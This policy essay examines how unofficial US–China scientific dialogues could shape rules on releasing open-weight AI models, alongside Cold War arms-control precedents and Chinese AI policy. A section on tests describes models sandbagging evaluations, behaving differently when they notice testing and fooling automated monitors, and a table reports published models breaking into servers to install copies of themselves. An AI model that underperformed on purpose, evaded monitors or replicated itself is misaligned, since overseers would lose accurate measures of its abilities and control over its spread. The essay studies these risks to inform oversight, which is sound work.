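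The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, though real companies often have both, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The designers also built in a route from start to finish, which a real network may not have. The test therefore measures whether a model can attack a badly defended company, and the results probably overstate what the model could do to a bank.

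The tests also understate the danger in other ways. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities. In earlier work, its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model, and that model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals still in place. This may not have mattered much, since GLM-5.2 never refused to develop working attacks in CAISI's test, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals stopped when UK AISI's testers tried again.

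### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements depend on a model trying as hard in a test as it would for a criminal. A model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

UK AISI has shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the best. They can do it subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models planning to underperform without being told to. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was in a test and behaved differently. This is reassuring about models from 2025 and earlier, but it is weaker evidence about current models, which may be better at recognising tests and hiding what they are doing.

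The testers' main reply is that they can check for sandbagging by reading a model's written reasoning and by using "probes", small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In UK AISI's tests, the probes worked well on small models but became less accurate when a larger model did a more complicated task, partly because models make genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and these can look like sandbagging.

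Testers have an advantage with open-weight models because they can inspect the weights and retrain the model to bring out its full ability, which UK AISI often can't do with closed models. A model that breaks into the practice network can clearly do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. But a model that fails may still be able to, so testers need to look for other evidence before they let anyone publish its weights.

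Cheating by developers may be the more immediate problem for a rule between rivals. A developer could train its model to imitate a weaker one during tests, and UK AISI found this harder to detect than a model following instructions to underperform. One precaution is to test several versions saved at different stages of training. A sudden drop in hacking ability, with no drop in ordinary programming ability, would be suspicious unless the developer could show that it had filtered the training data.

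### How much time the lag gives

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Governments could also use that lag to finish a rule about releases, but four to seven months is very little time for that. The last two IDAIS meetings were nine months apart.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open-weight models had trailed it by the usual lag, they would have matched its abilities between August and November. UK AISI warned against assuming they would, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had measured. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models on most measures.

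But Kimi K3 had already completed the network once, about three months after Mythos Preview appeared. GPT-5.5, the second model to complete it, succeeded in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Governments would have had about three months' warning from a threshold set at a single completion, and longer from one set at reliably exploiting flaws in Chrome, since Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing.

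Governments would therefore do better to agree on the tests and the consequence before any model reaches the threshold. When a closed model first crossed it, defenders would get access and open-weight developers would know that the rule would soon affect them. Governments could gain a little more time by testing closed models before release, as UK AISI sometimes does. They would still have to test open-weight models directly, because the lag is an average from past releases and the next model may not follow it.

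### What a threshold can still do

Published models have already crossed the red lines on some readings, and a new rule can't undo their release. The remaining question is which more dangerous abilities a rule could still keep out of models published later.

| Red line | What published models have done | What these tests have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Broken into weakly secured servers and installed working copies | Finding their own targets, or surviving while people try to remove them |
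| Weapons | Answered sensitive biology questions that American models more often refuse | How much they help a novice in a laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Completed a simulated company attack in one of ten runs | Beating an active security team, or running chosen code through the Chrome flaws |

Withholding another model that can do only what Qwen3.6-27B already does would achieve very little against replication. A threshold could still block the release of a model that finds its own targets or spreads despite resistance. It should also cover models that need only cheaper hardware to do what Qwen3.6-27B does. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a computer for their smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour, and those models may already run on the best consumer hardware. A version that ran on an ordinary laptop could spread to far more machines.

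A precautionary threshold makes more sense in biology. The direct evidence of danger is weaker, but so is the evidence of safety, and a mistake could kill a great many people. Developers could leave the most dangerous material out of training now, while researchers run trials with newer models. Most users would lose very little, because few need detailed help with dangerous viruses.

In the near term, a measured threshold could be most useful for cyber capabilities. In July 2026, the leading American models could exploit about half of the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench to run code of their choosing, and Kimi K3 could exploit none. A threshold at that level would have blocked a clearly more dangerous class of model without affecting any open-weight model in the two institutes' comparison. That may change with the next release. Because ExploitBench is public, the official test would also need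 its own secret flaws.

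## How have unofficial talks led to government commitments?

The scientists' red lines bind nobody until a government adopts them, even if the thresholds are well measured. Since the 1950s, unofficial talks have contributed to several government commitments, usually by giving officials something they lacked once their leaders wanted a deal. There is much less evidence that these talks have persuaded governments to give up things they wanted to keep.

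### Ways into government

Outside experts can give negotiators a shared vocabulary. Without one, American and Chinese officials might both promise "meaningful human control" of a weapon, mean different things by it, and discover this only after an accident. Experts from both countries can also develop a technical method together, such as a way to measure an explosion from a distance, and scientists on both sides trust it because they worked on it jointly. Some participants later advise or join a government and take what they learned with them.

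Participants in unofficial talks may also have a text ready when leaders need something to announce. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official, pointed out that Trump and Xi announced AI talks in May 2026 knowing they would meet again in September. They therefore created an expectation that their officials would make progress within four months.

R. David Edelman, another former official, told Hass that people in government don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue, so they rely on outsiders to explore the options. Governments also keep "total deniability" and can adopt some of the results or none. Edelman did not think track-two participants could claim better access than official negotiators, but he hoped they would contribute better ideas.

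### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

The IDAIS scientists wrote in their 2024 Beijing statement that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Three came from the Soviet Union and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, from China.

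The following year, the American, British and Soviet governments began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismometer. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviets suspected the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each other's territory to reduce the need for inspections. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

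The scientists' idea reached a head of government within three months, but it didn't produce a ban on underground tests. The Americans were still asking for seven inspections a year in early 1963. In August the three governments banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them with their own equipment. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

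Informal contacts may have done some harm. Khrushchev had gathered, partly from informal conversations, that Kennedy would accept a handful of inspections, and he felt misled when Kennedy refused. Misunderstandings like this are a risk whenever people who can't commit a government discuss what it might accept.

Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that contacts between scientists influenced Soviet arms policy. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, puts more weight on public anger about radioactive fallout. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement.

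The scientists may have had more influence through personal contacts than through any single proposal, though that influence is harder to trace. Jerome Wiesner attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and was already familiar with the Soviet scientists' arguments when he became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a threshold of 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

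Many American seismologists thought the official estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests were too high. Officials had relied heavily on measurements from Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore produces a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan. Different methods of eliciting an AI model's capabilities could cause the same kind of dispute over how capable it is.

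In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan by July. They learned more about how seismic waves travel through the rock there and showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners monitor the area around one of its most secret sites. The Academy's vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, also advised Gorbachev, which must have helped.

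Gorbachev had suspended nuclear tests in 1985, so at first there were no Soviet explosions to measure. When testing resumed in 1987, the Soviets required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test. In 1988 the two governments ran their own experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's site. In 1990 they agreed on verification rules, and the 1974 treaty came into force.

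Evangelista gives the scientists a good deal of credit for this too. But Gorbachev already wanted to show that he would accept monitoring, and the Reagan administration had been promoting its own method, which used a cable buried near the bomb. The NRDC project probably made official monitoring easier to accept, but it didn't persuade the United States to stop testing, which continued until 1992.

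Joint tests of public AI models would be similar to joint work with seismometers, but with a greater risk of spreading dangerous knowledge. Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for Track IIs* that US–China dialogues on advanced AI could spread such knowledge or reveal how capable one side's systems are.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The closest case in AI is the dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held since October 2019. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), it grew out of a forum in Beijing that July, after which Brookings approached Fu Ying, the Tsinghua centre's chair and a former vice foreign minister. Fu later signed several IDAIS statements.

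Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, worried that each country would build military AI because it misunderstood what the other was doing. Meserole also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and then spread, so a bilateral dialogue seemed a sensible start.

The participants published nothing for the first few years. Early on, each side wrote memos on how AI systems could fail. Meserole considered these especially useful, because a country that thinks its rival is ignorant of the dangers has a reason to cut corners. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed war games for the group, wrote scenarios about an accident that either country could have caused. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

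They also spent a lot of time defining terms. The group's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* sets American and Chinese definitions side by side instead of merging them. This doesn't resolve disagreements, but negotiators who read both versions will know where they are. Qian Xiao of the Tsinghua centre said that the five official nuclear powers took ten years to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms.

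The group held its 14th meeting in Munich in February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that more than 40 people attended and discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI by non-state actors. The group had started with military AI, but by then it was discussing several of the same dangers as IDAIS.

### Did the dialogue prepare the nuclear statement?

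In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Two months later, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team in the unofficial dialogue, said its participants had already agreed on this and that the presidents "endorsed this principle". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, claiming that five years of the dialogue had laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

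In spring 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both the American and Chinese teams thought humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' presidents made a similar statement about half a year later, so the timing is consistent with the unofficial talks having influenced it.

But the American government had reached this position without the group's 2024 article. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that the Pentagon had committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons. Others had also argued for the idea, including Scharre and Depp (2026) in a 2024 article. One expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree."

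If the dialogue changed a government's position, it was therefore probably China's. The evidence for this is thin, and the Chinese experts' acceptance of the principle had not settled their government's position by May 2024. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva that month, and the American official Tarun Chhabra said in June that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at those talks (The Washington Times, 2024).

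Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. If it did help, the two sides still arrived with different expectations about the agenda, which is why Hass called the talks "shambolic."

The Chinese position changed between May and November, but nobody has explained publicly how the dialogue contributed. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked what had changed. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied that the presidents had made no such agreement at their 2023 summit and now they had, and he left reporters to "fill in the gaps".

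Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, later wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to differ openly with its partner to agree to it. Sullivan called track-two talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments, and he didn't credit them with the result.

The dialogue may still have helped. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Scholars in Beijing who had spent years on the question could plausibly have reassured them that this proposal wasn't one. But Kahl named no official on either side who had relied on the group's work, and the strongest claims for its influence come from Brookings.

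The statement was also modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was not a formal agreement. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't mention AI that warns of an attack or advises a president how to respond. In 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, which the statement doesn't clearly forbid.

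### The September 2026 proposals

Two members of the dialogue proposed more specific limits in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Brookings published their articles together as *Advancing human control of military AI*, and Baptista and Chen (2026) summarised them for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one country could explain that an AI system had malfunctioned before the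 other treated the malfunction as an attack.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing US-China military hotline, because Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident in 2023. Lower-ranking Chinese officers can't respond until the leadership has decided what to say, which may take days.

Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Baptista and Chen wrote about them. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel, which resembles Jiang's hotline. The timing suggests the proposals may have influenced the agreement, but hotlines are an old idea, and officials could easily have thought of one themselves.

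Access to officials also works differently in the two capitals. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings stresses the need for a "green light from the top in China". A well-connected Chinese scholar can explain an idea to officials before leaders approve it, but those officials are unlikely to act on it without permission.

Experts in unofficial talks may also be too hopeful about what governments will accept. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety work to rate twelve topics for official talks. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll was tiny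 and drew largely on Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had negotiated with China.

### How IDAIS differs

| | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Security scholars, former officials and AI experts from two countries | Mostly senior AI scientists, from several countries |
| Publicity | Published nothing for the first few years | Publishes a signed statement after each meeting |
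| Main request | That humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Five red lines, plus registration, audits and safety cases |
| Who would have to change | Nobody immediately | Developers, and the governments that regulate them |
| Checking compliance | Very hard from outside | Fairly easy for published weights, hard for unpublished models |

Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua group were better suited to influence a nuclear statement because they knew how defence ministries work. IDAIS members are better able to design a test for a dangerous model, but IDAIS would probably benefit from more former negotiators, who could tell the scientists which requests an official might accept.

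Because the Brookings–Tsinghua talks were private, participants could explore sensitive ideas without having to defend them in public, but the talks' influence is hard to prove. IDAIS publishes its requests, so anyone can compare them with later laws. Its public statements can also reach legislators, journalists and companies that wouldn't be included in a private meeting. However, officials can't as easily present a public proposal as their own idea.

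The size of the request seems more important. Biden and Xi could approve one sentence without passing a law or consulting a company. Adopting the Venice framework would have required regulators, auditors, thresholds and a way to stop a private developer from deploying its model.

### Is a release threshold like the nuclear pledge?

The nuclear pledge didn't require either side to give up anything it was known to be planning. On the day of the statement, Sullivan said he didn't believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. A release threshold, by contrast, could stop several companies from publishing model weights, which is a central part of their business, and the burden would fall mostly on Chinese companies.

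How much the two governments would give up by agreeing to a threshold would depend on its level. A threshold set at the leading American models' ability to exploit Chrome would have required little of either government in July 2026, much like the nuclear pledge. But it might soon have stopped a developer from publishing a model.

The two commitments also differ in how much they depend on verification. Either country would find it very hard to see how the other makes nuclear decisions. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue who responded to Sisson, warned that a human nominally in control may do little more than approve what the machine recommends. The pledge is still useful because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither has much reason to break it.

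A government might well want to break a release threshold, for example to help a national champion win customers abroad. The threshold would therefore need better verification than the nuclear pledge, but it would also be easier to verify. Sullivan argues that AI is harder to verify than missiles because nobody can count algorithms or determine everything they can do. This is a serious problem for secret military systems, but a much smaller one for a published model, which anyone can test.

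The governments would also need the power to enforce the threshold on companies. Governments own their nuclear weapons and can decide how to use them, but private developers own the model weights. A president who promised to withhold dangerous models would need a law or a binding agreement with developers to keep the promise.

The Cold War cases suggest that a first threshold would be high. In 1963 the governments gave up the tests they could most easily do without, and in 1974 they chose a limit that still allowed tests of fairly large bombs. The scientists might reasonably accept a high threshold too, if it came with joint testing and a date for lowering it.

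Nuclear risk may simply be an unusually easy subject to agree on. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there might be more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI issues. A narrow promise not to allow publication of models that substantially help people make biological weapons would probably most resemble the 2024 pledge, since neither government would have to give up much. But officials would have to decide which models the promise covered, while the 2024 pledge didn't require them to define a nuclear weapon.

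## What did the red lines change in Chinese policy?

Official Chinese guidance has warned of dangers similar to those in the scientists' red lines since September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting. The scientists probably contributed to these warnings, although the evidence is mostly similar wording and people involved in both. The warnings have had little visible effect on open weights. The government still encourages developers to publish their models, and the restrictions officials have discussed seem mostly meant to keep China's best technology in the country.

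### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's version of the government institutes that test advanced models in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of well-connected experts.

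Andrew Yao was one of them. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his scientific work, which probably gives him some freedom to say alarming things. At a Shanghai conference in 2024 he warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, signed two of the first three IDAIS statements, and his institute co-hosted the association's launch. Fu Ying announced it to the public. Zhang Ya-Qin's part is less clear. He was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, but Singer and colleagues don't list him among the association's main builders.

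Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. In June 2024, Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and in July the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the institute. The result was a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between them.

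The network can represent China abroad and advise officials, but it has little power over developers. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website seemed to exist only in English. By contrast, the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, for example to see whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support but did not make clear which ministry provided it.

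The clearest trace of the scientists' statements is in a document the association shared at its launch. In Beijing the scientists had wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and the association wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the association's document is even closer, because it uses the ordinary word for distribution (分发). In both texts, this request follows one to keep track of the most advanced systems. Since Yao and Xue were involved in both projects, the drafters almost certainly knew the scientists' wording.

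The launch document also calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines." Its English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks. The scientists had proposed such thresholds in Venice. But the Chinese version asks only for early warnings, so an official in Beijing who reads it could miss the thresholds, which matter most for a rule about releases.

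### The five red lines in official guidance

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The table compares the three versions with the red lines, drawing mainly on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) for the first two and on TC260's text for the third.

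| Red line | Closest warning in the frameworks | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | AI might copy itself (2024 and 2025). AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement (2026) | Asks for vigilance but sets no limit |
| Power seeking | AI might seek power (2024 and 2025). Models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation (2026) | Easier to apply than "unduly", because a tester can check what the owner authorised |
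| Assisting weapon development | AI might make it easier for non-experts to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (2024) | Doesn't define how much help is too much |
| Cyberattacks | AI agents may form and carry out attacks by themselves, and AI lowers the skill that human attackers need (2026) | Broader, because it includes help for human hackers |
| Deception | Models may deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities (2026) | Doesn't require the deception to be consistent |

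TC260's catalogue of risks covers all five subjects of the scientists' red lines, and some of its wording is better for testing than theirs. But it lists as risks what the scientists wrote as prohibitions, and it also includes biased data and made-up answers. The committee calls AI innovation and development its "first priority". It also wants people to study "consensus guidelines" for catastrophic risks, which suggests it doesn't think anyone has settled on them yet.

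The framework is also guidance, so it can't by itself oblige a developer to withhold anything. In *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. The interviewer said the 2026 version includes prohibitions on certain conduct in downloading and using open models. Those would presumably apply to users, not to a developer deciding whether to publish a model.

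TC260 does recognise the main problem with open weights, which is that people can remove or bypass a model's safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. But it also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules, and it doesn't treat either kind as clearly safer.

Other Chinese rules and standards address some of the same concerns. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Under Chinese standards, outside bodies and security researchers would also test open models. These measures might catch a dangerous model, but The Straits Times doesn't describe any of them as blocking its publication.

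Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed safety commitments released by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. Singer and colleagues describe these as a domestic version of the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which developers from several countries agreed to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The Chinese commitments may have made thresholds more familiar, but in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from any of the three Chinese developers it assessed.

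### Did the wording come from the scientists?

In September 2024, the month TC260 published its first framework, Zhang Ya-Qin claimed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that China had used IDAIS statements as a reference. If Zhang meant that framework, the claim is plausible, because the pairing of self-replication with power seeking is fairly distinctive and senior officials had heard the scientists present both red lines in March.

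But the drafters could have found these ideas elsewhere. Western researchers had discussed self-copying, power-seeking AI for years before IDAIS existed. In 2021, a committee under China's science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, had also called for AI to stay "always under human control". Some of the influence may therefore have run the other way, with Chinese experts bringing into IDAIS a principle they had already put into official guidance.

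TC260's notice for the third version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (网信中国, 2026), presents the series as a way to carry out Beijing's own Global AI Governance Initiative. It names two drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator, and mentions neither IDAIS nor its signatories. Officials rarely credit outsiders, so the omission isn't strong evidence against Zhang's claim, but it doesn't support it either.

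Some later wording clearly came from the Party's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". TC260 repeated the list almost word for word in 2026, along with Xi's call, made in July that year, to keep AI under human control. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced Xi's thinking on the subject. This seems to me the most likely route for any influence, but also the hardest to prove, because leaders restate other people's ideas in their own words.

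The scientists and their allies probably made it easier for officials to talk about catastrophic risk. There is much less reason to think they led the government to impose any particular duty on developers. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions, which would explain why the association got a platform abroad but few powers at home.

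### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very quickly, AI might develop goals that people didn't expect and even threaten human survival.

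The scientists had said something similar in Shanghai in July 2025, when they described loss of control as partly a present danger. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan calls Qing's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and points out that Qing doesn't call for slowing AI down.

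*Qiushi*'s website published a digest of the recommendations eleven days later. The digest calls for "uncrossable" safety red lines but doesn't list any. It also opposes imposing a single regulatory model on every country, and suggests that governments build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, before turning to harder ones, which would include a shared release threshold.

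The essay also does not treat open weights as the main danger. Qing mentions criminals who use open-source tools to mass-produce fake content, and flaws in widely used open models that harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Qing complains that countries had no common rules for disclosing these flaws. Elsewhere Qing regrets that rivalry between states has obstructed "open-source sharing".

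### Why Beijing supports open weights

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi made four proposals for governing AI, the first on openness and the second on risk. 央视网's *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a state television report, presents the first as encouragement for open source. That month, Xinhua's *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026) called open AI technology "the common wealth" of humanity and argued that cheap Chinese models help developing countries most.

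Beijing also has practical reasons for this. According to the state television report, Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from the world's largest open-model site. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains how this might turn into influence. When foreign programmers build products on a Chinese model, the tools, technical standards and cloud services that go with it may spread too. A release threshold that delayed Chinese models would give those programmers a reason to choose others.

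Publishing model weights also helps Chinese companies win trust abroad, because foreign customers can keep their data on their own computers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li of Z.ai as saying in 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

The courts have made publication a little safer for developers. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court advised judges that they may excuse developers who release AI code modules free of charge, if those developers publicly explain what the software does and its safety risks. The lawyer You Yunting checked the licences of four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and found disclaimers but no such explanation (*最高院出台新规*, 2026). It's unclear whether weights count as code modules. If they do, developers have a new reason to investigate a model's risks before publishing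 it, but they could still describe a serious risk accurately and publish anyway.

Some of the scientists' allies share the official enthusiasm for open models. In an article about CnAISDA's launch, Fu Ying disagreed with Bengio about the dangers of publishing powerful models. Fu conceded that people may misuse open models more easily, but argued that outsiders can also find their faults more easily. According to Xinhua's *以开源之钥 启互联新篇* (2026), Zhang Ya-Qin praised openness in November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where the theme was open source. Neither position rules out withholding an unusually dangerous model. But officials are unlikely to make that exception unless IDAIS's Chinese members state it explicitly at home.

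### How Chinese developers decide

At the same conference, representatives of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax discussed why their companies publish models. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (Jia, 2026) reports that Gao Xi of DeepSeek wanted artificial general intelligence to arrive sooner and thought open research would speed it up. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's Qwen language models, stressed that publication lets people work on problems large companies ignore, such as minor languages. Alibaba has published more than 470 models.

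Liu acknowledged that publication cannot be undone and that users may get around a model's safeguards. According to Guangming's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026), Gao thought open publication could widen the safety problems AI causes, and said DeepSeek was studying ways to limit some abilities. Moonshot had already tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

But Liu rejected the idea of sorting models by ability and restricting access to the strongest, which is close to what the scientists want. He argued that developers probably underestimate what their current models can do, and that better training methods may unlock hidden abilities years after publication. Instead, he wanted laws and industry norms that work outside the model.

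The objection is a good reason not to base a threshold on a single test of the model as it stands, but it is a poor argument for publishing the weights. If a model may be more dangerous than it looks, the developer has more reason to withhold it, and regulators have more reason to add a safety margin. Laws against misuse would help, but they won't deter a criminal whom the police can't find.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best example so far of a Chinese developer delaying a release for safety. The company described the delay in August 2026, and the full weights were public by 23 September, according to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026). The delay lasted less than two months. Zhou also reports that the model scored 84.5 on one test of finding software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, though one test can't show that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking overall.

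Signing a red line may not have changed much either. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the red line against AI improving itself without human approval and assistance, but in 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. This needn't cross the line if people approve and assist, though "fully" suggests they would have little part in it.

### Signs of possible limits

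In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Officials also talked about making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

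The report relies on three unnamed people, two of whom said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The ministry and the companies didn't respond to questions. The scope was still under discussion, the limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear that they would ever take effect. The report is therefore fairly good evidence that officials were considering the limits, but weak evidence that they would adopt them.

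Any limits had little visible effect in the following months. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July, and state television celebrated it as the largest open model in the world. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai published their new flagship models over the next two months, and Tencent released another open model around the Wuzhen conference in November. The ministry may still have been working on rules for later models or may have dropped the idea.

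A less publicised proposal is closer to what the scientists want. At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts suggested three tiers for open-source AI. Developers would only have to register basic tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to use within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. This shows that a duty to withhold weights is respectable enough for Chinese legal experts to propose, but the proposal was only advice and the court did not adopt it.

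The export talks and the scientists' proposal also have different aims. An export rule holds back valuable models, so it might block a harmless model that is very good at designing chips and allow a less valuable one that helps people make weapons. Restricting a model to domestic users would do little for safety, because anyone in China could send the weights abroad, and criminals in China would still have access to them.

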